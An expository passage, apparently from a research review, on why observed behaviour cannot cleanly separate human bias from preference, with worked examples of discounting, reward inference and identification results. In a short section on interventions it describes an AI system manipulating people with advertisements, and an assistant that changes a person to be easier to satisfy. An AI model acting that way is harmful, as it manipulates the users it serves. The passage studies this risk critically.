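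Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. No method can do better with the same information, but the result may still be poor. For example, the sophisticated gym agent described earlier, for whom exercising costs 16 and brings a benefit of 30, behaves identically to an agent for whom exercising costs 1 and brings no benefit. If the training data contained equal numbers of both, the method would infer a benefit of 15 for everyone, which is wrong for both kinds of agent.

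To use the method on people, we would also need thousands of tasks in which we know what they want, and they would need to have the same biases in those tasks as in the rest of their lives. Games with a score could provide the tasks. But Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that a person's present bias for money barely predicts their present bias for work, so a bias learned from a game may not apply outside it.

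*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the other assumption, that people are close to optimal, and also does so without a planner. The observer sets an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes, and keeps every reward function under which the behaviour stays within that limit. For example, the observer might know everything about the sophisticated gym agent except the benefit b. The agent goes home, giving up a plan that would be worth b − 17 to a consistent person. If the observer allows for a loss of up to 5, b could be anything up to 22. The true value of 30 is included only if the limit is at least 13, which is the amount this agent loses because of the bias. So the observer needs to know how much a person's bias harms them, but not what kind of bias it is. A generous limit keeps the true reward function in the set, along with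 many others.

### Tuning the noise parameter

A much easier approach is to keep the noisily rational model but estimate its noise parameter α, which researchers often set to 1 or some other convenient number. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) asked for five pieces of feedback on each of four tasks with a known reward, found the α that made this feedback most probable, and used that value to infer unknown rewards.

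In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, assuming too high an α did much more damage than assuming too low a one. Suppose Maya prefers fruit but takes cake by mistake. An observer who started at even odds and assumes α = 1 still gives a probability of 27 per cent to her preferring fruit, while one who assumes α = 10 gives it about 1 in 22,000. If Maya takes fruit as usual, the second observer becomes almost certain that she prefers it. The first is less sure than necessary but still favours the truth, at 73 per cent. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a person never errs, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever α the observer assumes. If a person does err, the modelled probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as α rises. They therefore recommend guessing low when in doubt.

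A fitted α can also partly account for a systematic bias. Suppose all of Maya's options pay off tomorrow, and she gives tomorrow half the weight of today. With α = 1, she chooses exactly as a patient person with α = 0.5 would, so an observer who fitted α = 0.5 would still infer her preferences correctly. This fails when some options pay off sooner than others, because no single α can shrink only the later rewards.

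In the simulations, fitting α reduced the harm from short-sightedness, though often by less than knowing the bias would have, and it did not reduce the harm from optimism. The best-fitting α for a short-sighted person was about the same whatever the rewards were, so a value measured on one task held for the next. For an optimist it varied a great deal, which makes sense because an optimist's beliefs depend on the rewards. Even when α was stable, the observer could not always identify the right reward function. With extremely short-sighted people, noisy rationality fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function.

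Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting α helped when learning from the steering, where people made many errors, but made little difference when learning from the comparisons, which they found easy. The study is weak evidence about biases in judgement because it had so few people and their errors came largely from the controls.

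If a bias makes someone choose the worse option most of the time, no positive α will lead an observer to infer that they prefer the better one. Maya takes the cake beside the till on 73 days in 100, so a fitted α could at best fall to zero, and the observer would then ignore her choices. That is safer than concluding that she prefers cake, but it also discards the evidence from the 27 days on which she chose what she wanted.

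### Giving less weight to feedback that looks biased

Horter and colleagues try to keep those 27 days. Instead of using the same α for every comparison, they give each one its own value,

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

where D is the probability, as estimated by a language model acting as judge, that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The 30 and the 0.4 are the settings for their main experiment. With D = 0.3, α is 0.95, and with D = 0.5 it is 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch. It depends on which answer the annotator picked, and not only on whether the question invites a bias. An annotator who avoids the trap therefore keeps full weight.

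The main experiment used a collection of about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases, each reduced to one right answer and one biased answer. The annotators were simulated. For every label that favoured the right answer, Horter and colleagues added three that favoured the biased one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. On new questions, the results were:

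| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Standard (α = 1 for every label) | 1.8% |
| α set by the judge | 67.6% |

The drop to 1.8 per cent shows how much the later stage of training can amplify a bias. When biased labels outnumber unbiased ones three to one, the biased answer scores only moderately higher, but a language model trained to maximise the score will then choose it nearly every time. Lowering α to 0.5 or 0.1 for all labels didn't help, because this widens the gap between the scores without changing which is higher. With separate values of α, the right answer scores higher once each biased label has less than a third of the weight of an unbiased one. When the simulated annotators favoured the biased answer five to one, the method still reached 53.5 per cent.

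These gains depend on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, the method beat standard training by over 80 percentage points. For the four where the judge was little better than chance, it gained at most one point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge, using 20 questions with known answers for each bias to find the types where it was systematically wrong and reversing its verdicts there. A smaller experiment tested overconfidence and seven other biases. The method got 49.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with about 10 per cent for standard training, but with only 21 test questions it was not clearly better than no training.

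Each question in these experiments also has a right answer. One asks whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, whatever anyone prefers. A choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later often has no right answer. If Maya takes £100 today over £110 next week, she may be present-biased, or she may have rent to pay. A judge that marked the choice as biased would replace her preference with its own judgment, and nothing in the labels could show the mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is stronger for the Linda question than for choices like Maya's.

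### A discount rate that is wrong on purpose

An assistant may not need an accurate model of a person if it only has to make one kind of decision. Moore and colleagues consider an app that nudges a user towards a goal such as daily physiotherapy. The user discounts hyperbolically and may settle for a nearer, smaller reward, such as watching television. A nudge makes them temporarily more patient. If the app fails to nudge a user who needs it, they don't reach the goal, whereas an unnecessary nudge only annoys them.

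Planning with hyperbolic discounting takes a lot of computation, so Moore and colleagues looked for an exponential discount factor that would be safe to use in its place. They chose

γ = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the person's hyperbolic discount rate. A hyperbolic discounter loses the largest fraction of a reward's value in the first step of waiting. This γ applies the same steep loss to every step, so the simulated person in the app's model is at least as impatient as the real one.

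Suppose k = 1, which makes γ one half. Television is one step away and physiotherapy, worth 1, is three steps away. To the real Maya, physiotherapy is worth 1/4 now, so she chooses television if it is worth more than 0.5. In the app's model, physiotherapy is worth only 1/8 now, so the app predicts that she will choose television if it is worth more than 0.25. If television is worth 0.6, she needs a nudge and gets one. If it is worth 0.4, she would do her exercises without a nudge but gets one anyway. Whatever television is worth in this example, the app nudges her if she needs it.

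Moore and colleagues prove that this holds in general if several conditions are met. The app must have the correct value of k and a correct model of how the person's actions lead from one situation to the next. Each action must have a predictable result and no penalty along the way, and the person must choose without random error. The app's model must also treat a nudge as making the person perfectly patient. They also show that an older exponential approximation, γ = exp(−k), is just as safe but causes more unnecessary nudges.

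They then relaxed most of these conditions in simulations with 1,000 random environments. The app had to learn from experience where each action led. It did better with the conservative γ than with a hyperbolic model that used the person's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately, but its remaining errors more often led the app to assume that someone would reach the goal unaided. When the app knew from the start where actions led, the hyperbolic model did as well as possible, so the problem came from combining that model with incomplete knowledge of where actions led. Nudging at every step would have missed nobody, but it annoyed people so often that it did badly overall.

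The exponential model did best because it erred in a direction that is harmless for nudging, but the same error distorts inferences about values. Suppose the app had to infer the value of physiotherapy to Maya from her indifference between it and television worth 0.5. With γ = 1/2, it would infer a value of 2, double the true value. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the app was given the rewards. Moore and colleagues leave open whether some exponential rate would be good enough for inferring rewards. They also left out preference reversals, which an exponential model can't produce, so an app using one could not identify when to offer Maya a way to commit herself in advance.

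### Language models as models of biased people

Language models learn from a large record of how people behave and explain themselves, so they might already contain a usable model of human bias. Horter and colleagues' judge partly relies on this. The evidence so far is mixed, and much of it comes from small or older models.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several 2024 language models to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule and only 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

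Liu and colleagues also had the models infer what someone likes from what they chose. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Such a model would therefore infer what Maya wants much as a sensible stranger would, and it will overestimate her rationality if strangers do.

Bini and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. If the same pattern holds when models predict other people, it would be a particular problem for predicting overconfidence, which is a bias in beliefs.

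Small models do badly on choices over time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Their discount rates varied wildly from trial to trial, while people answer such questions consistently more than 90 per cent of the time. Reasoning aloud made the smaller model more fixed in its present bias, which it justified by citing, for example, the risk of inflation over a seven-day wait. Telling the models to answer as a heroin user made the smaller one more impulsive and the larger one less impulsive, apparently because the larger one drew on stories of recovery. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several trained to reason, did not even become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew.

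Models can reproduce a bias without capturing what makes it stronger or weaker. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans showed human-like biases, but they mostly failed to match whether and how people's biases changed after a more demanding conversation. An observer needs to know how such conditions affect a bias to judge whether Maya's choice at midnight is less reliable than her choice at noon.

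A model of the average person is also not enough, because present bias and overconfidence vary so much between people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) found that most language models failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers to two survey questions about consumer spending. The best of a separate class of systems, which the paper calls decision models, came closer to that spread but were no better at matching the most common answer. One reason for such gaps, according to *Cross-Centaur* (2026), is that language models learn to generate text rather than to imitate how people decide.

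Language models also have biases. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and found biased answers in 18 to 57 per cent of cases. A judge that shares a bias with the annotators may not notice it in their answers. Researchers could test more directly whether a language model can account for bias by using the tasks with known rewards that Ghosal and colleagues used. They would give people a goal and check whether the model can work it out from their choices, despite any biases.

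## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

The methods in the last two sections all assume something about the person, such as what kind of bias they have or what they want in some of their tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of data can replace these assumptions. Other results show how much an observer can learn once some assumptions are in place, and for present bias this is often less than one would hope.

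### One impatient choice

Suppose Maya can have a treat worth 10 to her today or a treat worth 15 tomorrow, and she takes the smaller one on 73 days in 100. With α = 1, this is how she would choose if waiting were worth 9 to her. There are several ways it could be:

- *Present bias*: she has β = 0.6 and δ = 1, so the larger treat is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9. The day before, she would have planned to wait.
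- *A taste for the present*: she discounts exponentially with γ = 0.6 per day, which also makes the larger treat worth 9. She cares that much less about tomorrow whenever anyone asks her, and has no regrets.
- *A false belief*: she doesn't discount at all, but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the larger treat will arrive. In fact it is certain.

If Maya is present-biased, an assistant should help her keep to her plan. If she is impatient, it should leave her alone, and if she is mistaken, it should tell her that the treat is coming. Watching her make this choice repeatedly would not help the assistant decide which to do.

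A stranger explanation could also be true, that Maya hates treats and is drawn to whatever is worst for her. If the smaller treat is worth −10 to her and waiting for the larger one is worth −9, this explanation predicts the same choices with the same probabilities, but an assistant who believed it would take all her treats away.

We could use Maya's other choices to distinguish present bias, impatience and false belief if we assumed, for example, that a treat is worth the same to her on any day. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn without such assumptions.

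### Any behaviour fits any reward function

An observer who knows how the environment works and what Maya would do in every possible situation has nothing left to learn by watching her. The observer must still split her policy into a planner and a reward function. A pair fits if the planner produces her policy when given that reward function.

Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits. To prove this, take a planner that ignores the reward function and always does what Maya does. It fits whether she loves cake, hates cake or has never thought about it. Three odd pairs are especially easy to construct:

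- Maya wants nothing. Every reward is zero, and her planner is just a list of what she does.
- Maya wants to do exactly what she does. Each action she would take has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and she always picks the highest reward.
- Maya wants to avoid everything she does. Each action she would take has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and she always picks the lowest reward.

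Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, who would keep smoking even if a cure existed. If we knew everything Bob does, we might still not know whether he values smoking. Without assumptions about the planner, the same is true of any person and anything they might value.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on the inferred preferences. Suppose Maya's possible lives score between 0 and 10 on some reward function, and an assistant gives her one that scores 7. That life is 3 short of the best, but if she wants the opposite, it is 7 short. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, which Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits Maya's behaviour.

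### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. An observer could do the same, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. One might expect this to rule out the odd pairs.

Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't separate bias from preference, because any short description of the sensible pair of planner and reward function can be turned into a description of an odd pair that is almost as short. Suppose a program of a million characters describes Maya's real wants and biases. Running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into "a reward of 1 for whatever she does". The odd pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the sensible pair, and it will be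 shorter if there is a shorter way to write down her policy. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function takes only a few characters, so simplicity can't distinguish what Maya wants from its exact opposite either.

This argument assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language that represents the sensible pair with a single character, but they would first have to know which pair was sensible.

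At best, then, the sensible pair is only as simple as the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that it is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for things, and seems to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So two observers could agree about everything Maya does and still disagree about which of her choices reflect what she wants and which are mistakes. Their claim that the sensible pair is more complex seems plausible, but even if the pairs are equally simple, the observer can't use simplicity to choose between them.

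Other measures of complexity have the same problem. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still leaves odd pairs of planner and reward function among the simplest. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but an observer could combine those pairs into one that meets the requirement, in which Maya wants nothing in half of all situations and wants to do exactly what she does in the other half.

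### Assumptions that make inference possible

People regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. The result applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, called *normative assumptions*. An observer might assume, for example, that people rarely want to be in pain. This would rule out the explanation that Maya wants to burn her hand but is too incompetent to do it more often. With a few such assumptions, observers could learn much of the rest from data.

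Another option is to assume that a person plans the same way in different tasks and that the observer knows the rewards in some of them. Shah and colleagues did this when they trained a network to learn the planner. Suppose Maya plays the same game twice with the prizes in different places, and moves towards the prizes both times. A planner that ignores rewards can't explain why her moves changed, and a planner that seeks the lowest reward would have moved her away from the prizes. But the observer has to assume that she wants the prizes, which is safe in most games and much less safe for what she eats or how late she stays up.

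An observer could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds those two cards. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she bet when they were good or when they were bad. For a human Alice, someone would first have to find out what in her brain represents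 her chance of winning.

Asking Alice is easier, but her answers are also behaviour, so they are part of the policy that the observer is trying to explain. To treat "I wish I had waited" as evidence of a mistake, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This is often reasonable, but it is still an assumption about how her preferences produce her words.

### When the observer knows the discount function

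Even if the observer has the right planner and knows exactly how Maya discounts, her rewards can still be too ambiguous for the observer to tell what she should do if she were consistent, as the gym example showed. A simpler example, based on a proof in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, shows where the ambiguity comes from.

Maya can stay at home, or walk to a café and order tea or coffee there one step later, which ends the outing. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward one step away has a weight of 1/2. Here are two versions of what she might want:

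| | Tea-lover | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the café | 0 | 1 |
| Tea | 4 | 2 |
| Coffee | 3 | 1 |
| Staying at home | 3 | 3 |
| Value of going, to Maya | 0 + 4/2 = 2 | 1 + 2/2 = 2 |
| Value of going, with γ = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |

The walker values the walk 1 more than the tea-lover does, and values everything she can do at the café 2 less. She can reach the café only by walking. Maya halves the 2 when she decides whether to go, so the changes cancel out. Once she is at the café, both drinks have lost the same amount, so her choice between them doesn't change. With α = 1, both versions of Maya stay at home 73 per cent of the time and order tea on 73 per cent of their visits. But a consistent planner with γ = 0.9 would value the trip 0.8 less with the walker's preferences, because 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. That planner would go to the café with the tea-lover's preferences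 and stay at home with the walker's.

The two gym agents who behaved identically differ by fifteen times the same trade. One finds exercise 15 units less unpleasant than the other does, but gets 30 units less benefit from it one step later.

Exponential discounters' rewards are ambiguous in a similar way, but the ambiguity does no harm if the observer plans with the same γ. If Maya had γ = 0.9, the observer could not detect an extra reward of 1 for the walk together with a loss of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 at the café. The two changes would also cancel out in the observer's own planning. The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone infers rewards under one discount function and plans with another, as an assistant must do to correct a person's hyperbolic discounting.

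### What the theorems require

The general results cover people who choose by the Boltzmann formula, using their own hyperbolic or other non-exponential valuations. Every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, so that these valuations stay finite. For naive and sophisticated people, Skalse and Abate describe the ambiguity exactly. An observer can learn from behaviour only how much better one action is than another in the same state, by the person's own valuation. If the observer raises or lowers the values of all the actions in any state by the same amount, some reward function will match the new values.

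Skalse and Abate need two more conditions to show that the ambiguity can change the best consistent policy. The person's actions must affect the chance of reaching at least one state where the episode continues, which is true of almost any environment worth studying. The person's weight on the next step must also differ from γ. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/9 has a weight of exactly 0.9 on the next step, so this theorem doesn't apply to them if the observer plans with γ = 0.9. A weaker theorem still applies. If two discount functions differ at any delay that an episode could contain, then in at least one environment the rewards inferred under one are too ambiguous for planning with the other.

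The theorems allow rewards of any size, so some of the alternatives are hard to believe. Suppose staying at home were worth 0 to the tea-lover instead of 3. For a consistent planner to stay at home, we would have to add more than 4.5 to the value of the walk and subtract more than 9 from the value of the tea, making the tea worth less than −5. She would then love the walk to the café but strongly dislike the tea she drinks there. An observer with even a rough idea of what people enjoy could dismiss this. The ambiguity is more serious when the options are close in value, as in the table.

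Watching Maya in a second environment could also help. Suppose the café has a queue that delays the drinks by one more step. The tea-lover now values the trip at 4/3 = 1.33, and the walker values it at 1 + 2/3 = 1.67. The tea-lover would go 16 per cent of the time and the walker 21 per cent, so the observer could eventually distinguish them if Maya doesn't mind queueing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied how to combine several environments for exponential discounters. Skalse and Abate cite their work but don't prove how far it applies to hyperbolic discounting. More environments don't solve the problem if the planner is also unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's odd pairs can fit the behaviour in all of them.

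### When economists can identify discounting

Economists usually have to infer the discount function as well as the rewards, and choices alone don't determine both. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows this for people whose preferences are consistent over time and who know the true odds of everything that could happen. An economist can pick any discount factor, any distribution for the noise and any rewards for one reference option, and exactly one set of rewards for the other options will then fit the data. For example, someone who goes to the dentist may care about their teeth in ten years' time, or may care only about today and like being at the dentist's. Knowing that the person faces a final date or can make an irreversible choice, such as retiring, doesn't help.

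A common solution is an *exclusion restriction*, which assumes that something about the future affects a choice without affecting its immediate reward. Suppose Maya is deciding whether to study today for a test tomorrow. Studying is equally unpleasant for every test and guarantees a pass, and not studying is worth 0. Passing one test is worth 4 to her and passing another is worth 8. She studies 27 per cent of the time for the first test and 73 per cent for the second. With α = 1, studying must be worth −1 for the first test and +1 for the second. An extra 4 tomorrow therefore adds 2 to the value of studying today, so she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.5. The unpleasantness of studying must then be 3.

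In real data, economists also have to estimate the value of passing from people's later choices, which makes exclusion restrictions less powerful than they look. Magnac and Thesmar showed that an exclusion restriction can identify the discount factor, but their restriction applies to a combination of present and future rewards, which is harder to judge than the unpleasantness of an evening's study. Abbring and Daljord (2020) found that restricting only the immediate reward narrows the range of possible discount factors but may leave more than one.

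Maya's weight of 0.5 also doesn't show whether she is present-biased. It is the product β × δ, so she could be present-biased, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, or consistent over time, with β = 1 and δ = 0.5. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) addresses this problem for sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias. Without restrictions, any β and δ fit the data. Two exclusion restrictions give two equations and leave a finite number of possible pairs, often just one.

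That result assumes unlimited data. When Abbring and colleagues simulated realistic amounts of data from a three-period problem, they could estimate β × δ precisely, but not β or δ separately. The two factors play almost the same role in the equations, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. β would be more useful to an assistant than δ, because someone with a low β may need help keeping to a plan, while someone with a low δ may not want the plan at all.

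Their method doesn't readily extend to naive people. Fang and Wang (2015), who studied present bias in decisions about mammograms, published a proof that covered partial naivety, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that it was incorrect and incomplete.

Researchers have obtained stronger results under other assumptions. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that for a sophisticated person with a fixed final date, the way choices change over time can determine β, δ and the rewards exactly. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* applies related methods to decisions about insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Orissa, India, and estimates that a little over two-thirds of the sample were time-inconsistent. For naive people, that paper's conditions only narrow the preferences to a set of possibilities.

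### Why leaving things late is weak evidence of present bias

Many people do a task just before its deadline, and they may do so with or without present bias. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) models a person whose net benefit from doing the task varies randomly from day to day, and an observer who sees only when the person does it. In this model, among people who haven't yet done the task, the chance of doing it rises towards the deadline whether or not they are present-biased. Any β and δ can explain any such rising pattern if the person is sophisticated or fully naive, because some distribution of daily benefits will make them fit.

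Suppose Maya has today and tomorrow to fill in a form. On each day, there is a 30 per cent chance that doing it is worth 10 to her, a 30 per cent chance that it is worth 1, and a 40 per cent chance that she is too busy for it to be worth doing. Tomorrow she will do it unless she is busy, so there is a 60 per cent chance she does it then if she hasn't already. If she is consistent and doesn't discount, waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.3. She therefore does the form today only if it is worth 10, which has a 30 per cent chance. If she is present-biased with β = 0.5, waiting is worth 1.65 and she behaves the same way, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she is biased.

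Steinhardt and Evans assume that their procrastinating student, Alice, finds writing her paper equally unpleasant every day. Under that assumption, she looks inconsistent when she leaves it until the last possible day, but a real observer would rarely know whether the assumption was true.

Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider point out that Heidhues and Strack consider a fixed environment with a single deadline. Changing the incentives could reveal more. Suppose Maya gets an immediate bonus worth 1.5 to her for doing the form today. If doing the form would otherwise be worth 1, it is now worth 2.5. That is more than 1.65 but less than 3.3, so only the present-biased Maya does it. She now has a 60 per cent chance of doing it today, while the consistent Maya's chance is still 30 per cent.

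Abbring and colleagues also recommend using more direct evidence, such as preference reversals and people's willingness to restrict their own future choices. They argue that exclusion restrictions perform poorly because they don't capture reversals well, and reversals distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience.

### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask when an AI system could detect a user's bias by changing what happens to the user. They study biases in how people perceive results and don't consider discounting.

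Suppose Maya buys lunch from one of four stalls each day and gradually learns which is best. The stalls serve a good lunch 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent of the time. She recognises a good lunch as good only 75 per cent of the time, and mistakes a bad one for good 15 per cent of the time, so the stalls seem to her to serve a good lunch 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent of the time. A person with accurate perceptions would have the same experience at stalls that really did serve good lunches at those rates, and would visit them in the same pattern. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the visits can't distinguish the two people, however long the record. In simulations, none of the methods they tried did better than a coin toss. The observer would do better if they also knew how good the lunches were, just as an observer who knows the true odds can learn more about a person's beliefs.

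Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what Maya already believes. If she is confident that a stall is good, she tends to perceive even its bad lunches as good. The observer can test for this by making the stall serve only bad lunches and seeing whether Maya keeps going back or soon goes elsewhere, as she would if she were unbiased. When the simulated observer could also force users to keep choosing the same option, 16 failures in a row identified the bias with 95 per cent accuracy. When users could choose freely, it took 27 rounds, and the observer made unbiased users fail about 10 times each.

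The test works only if the user starts out confident and has roughly the kind of confirmation bias the observer assumes. It reveals nothing about a user with a fixed misperception who never mistakes bad results for good ones. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias by watching alone. They tested the method on simulated users and a small language model, but not on people. They also say that making up results should be strictly prohibited, and that safe tests on people need consent, low stakes and evidence that people can check. They warn that forcing 16 failures in a row would severely frustrate users, lose their trust or make them give up.

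Another danger of intervening is that it can create the behaviour the observer then interprets. A system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product, and conclude that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant trying to maximise a person's reward, but unsure what the person wants, may expect to do better by turning them into someone easier to satisfy.

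For the three explanations of Maya's impatient choice, honest and harmless interventions would be enough. The observer could ask her to choose a day earlier, when both treats are in the future, or show her that the larger treat is certain to arrive. With α = 1, she would choose the smaller treat this often:

| | Original choice | Choosing a day earlier | Knowing the larger treat is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
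| Present-biased Maya | 73% | 5% | 73% |
| Impatient Maya | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| Mistaken Maya | 73% | 73% | under 1% |

These tests still depend on an assumption about what Maya enjoys. Suppose she isn't present-biased but enjoys a treat two-thirds more when she takes it spontaneously. The smaller treat is then worth 16.7 to her today, compared with 15 for waiting. If she chooses a day earlier, neither treat is spontaneous, and they are worth 10 and 15. With α = 0.6, she would choose the smaller treat 73 per cent of the time today and 5 per cent of the time a day earlier, just as the present-biased Maya would. An assistant should probably help the present-biased Maya to wait and let the spontaneous Maya have the smaller treat. Because their choices are the same, it can't tell which Maya it is helping without some view of what makes a choice a mistake.

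## When a departure from the standard model is a mistake

Many economists would call Maya's choice of the smaller treat a mistake if she discounts hyperbolically, because hyperbolic discounters abandon their own plans. But most of the evidence for the hyperbolic curve comes from questions that people answered on a single day, and several theories predict such a curve without any failure of self-control. Some of these theories imply that Maya is behaving sensibly, while others imply that she is making a mistake that more willpower would not fix.

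### Rewards that may vanish or arrive early

Suppose Maya cares as much about next month as about today, but knows that a promised reward may disappear before she gets it. If the risk is a constant rate λ, the reward is still available after a delay t with probability e^(−λt), so she discounts exponentially. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* compares this to the interest a creditor charges to cover the risk of default.

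In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens if she doesn't know λ. Suppose she thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, and gives each rate the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), an exponential distribution with a mean of k. To find the weight of a reward at delay t, she averages e^(−λt) over all possible rates:

d(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity

= (1/k) × ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ

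= (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k)

= 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The curve flattens because rewards that have already lasted a long time are probably the safe ones. Suppose a reward's daily risk of loss is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 50 per cent. On average, 70 per cent of rewards survive the first day. Nearly all of those that survive ten days have the lower risk, so about 90 per cent of them survive the eleventh.

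People seem to doubt distant promises in this way. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, participants' estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, and those whose estimates fell faster discounted more steeply. This doesn't show that the doubts caused the discounting, since someone who dislikes waiting may look for reasons not to trust a promise.

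Sozou's theory, like the similar model from Schultheis and colleagues, makes discounting steep at first but doesn't make Maya abandon a plan to wait. Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) that under Sozou's theory, she should instead become more willing to wait the longer the rewards remain available.

Dasgupta and Maskin derive reversals from a different uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. Its best choice can change over time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Raspberries worth 10 to the bird are due to ripen on day 6 and blackberries worth 12 on day 10. Judged from the start, each bush also has an 8 per cent chance of ripening on any given earlier day. Every day there is a 10 per cent chance that crows will strip the bush. At first, the blackberries have the higher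 expected value, 6.5 against 6.1. If nothing has ripened by day 5, the raspberries are worth 9.0 and the blackberries 8.3, so the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and most of that chance has gone.

This bird gains by changing its mind. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that suit such situations, but that these urges can cause mistakes when the dates are fixed, as they are in most experiments.

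### Rewards that are hard to picture

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a person who doesn't discount at all but can only guess how much she will enjoy something later. Her mental picture of a reward is right on average, but it contains a random error whose variance, σ²_ε × t, grows with the delay. She also knows that rewards of this kind have an average value μ and a variance σ²_u. Bayes' rule gives her best guess:

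best guess = μ + (mental picture − μ) / (1 + kt), where k = σ²_ε / σ²_u

If μ is zero, her guess is on average the true value divided by 1 + kt, so she behaves like a hyperbolic discounter. For example, with k = 1 per day, she will on average reverse her choice between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11.

Gabaix and Laibson compare a person who sees future rewards unclearly to a driver who judges a distant pothole to be small and sees its real size too late to avoid it. Better eyesight would help the driver, but more self-control would not. Such a person doesn't want to restrict her later choices, because she expects to see the options more clearly by then. Unlike present bias, the theory also predicts that if rewards of some kind are usually worth 1, one that is really worth 0.5 will look better the further away it is.

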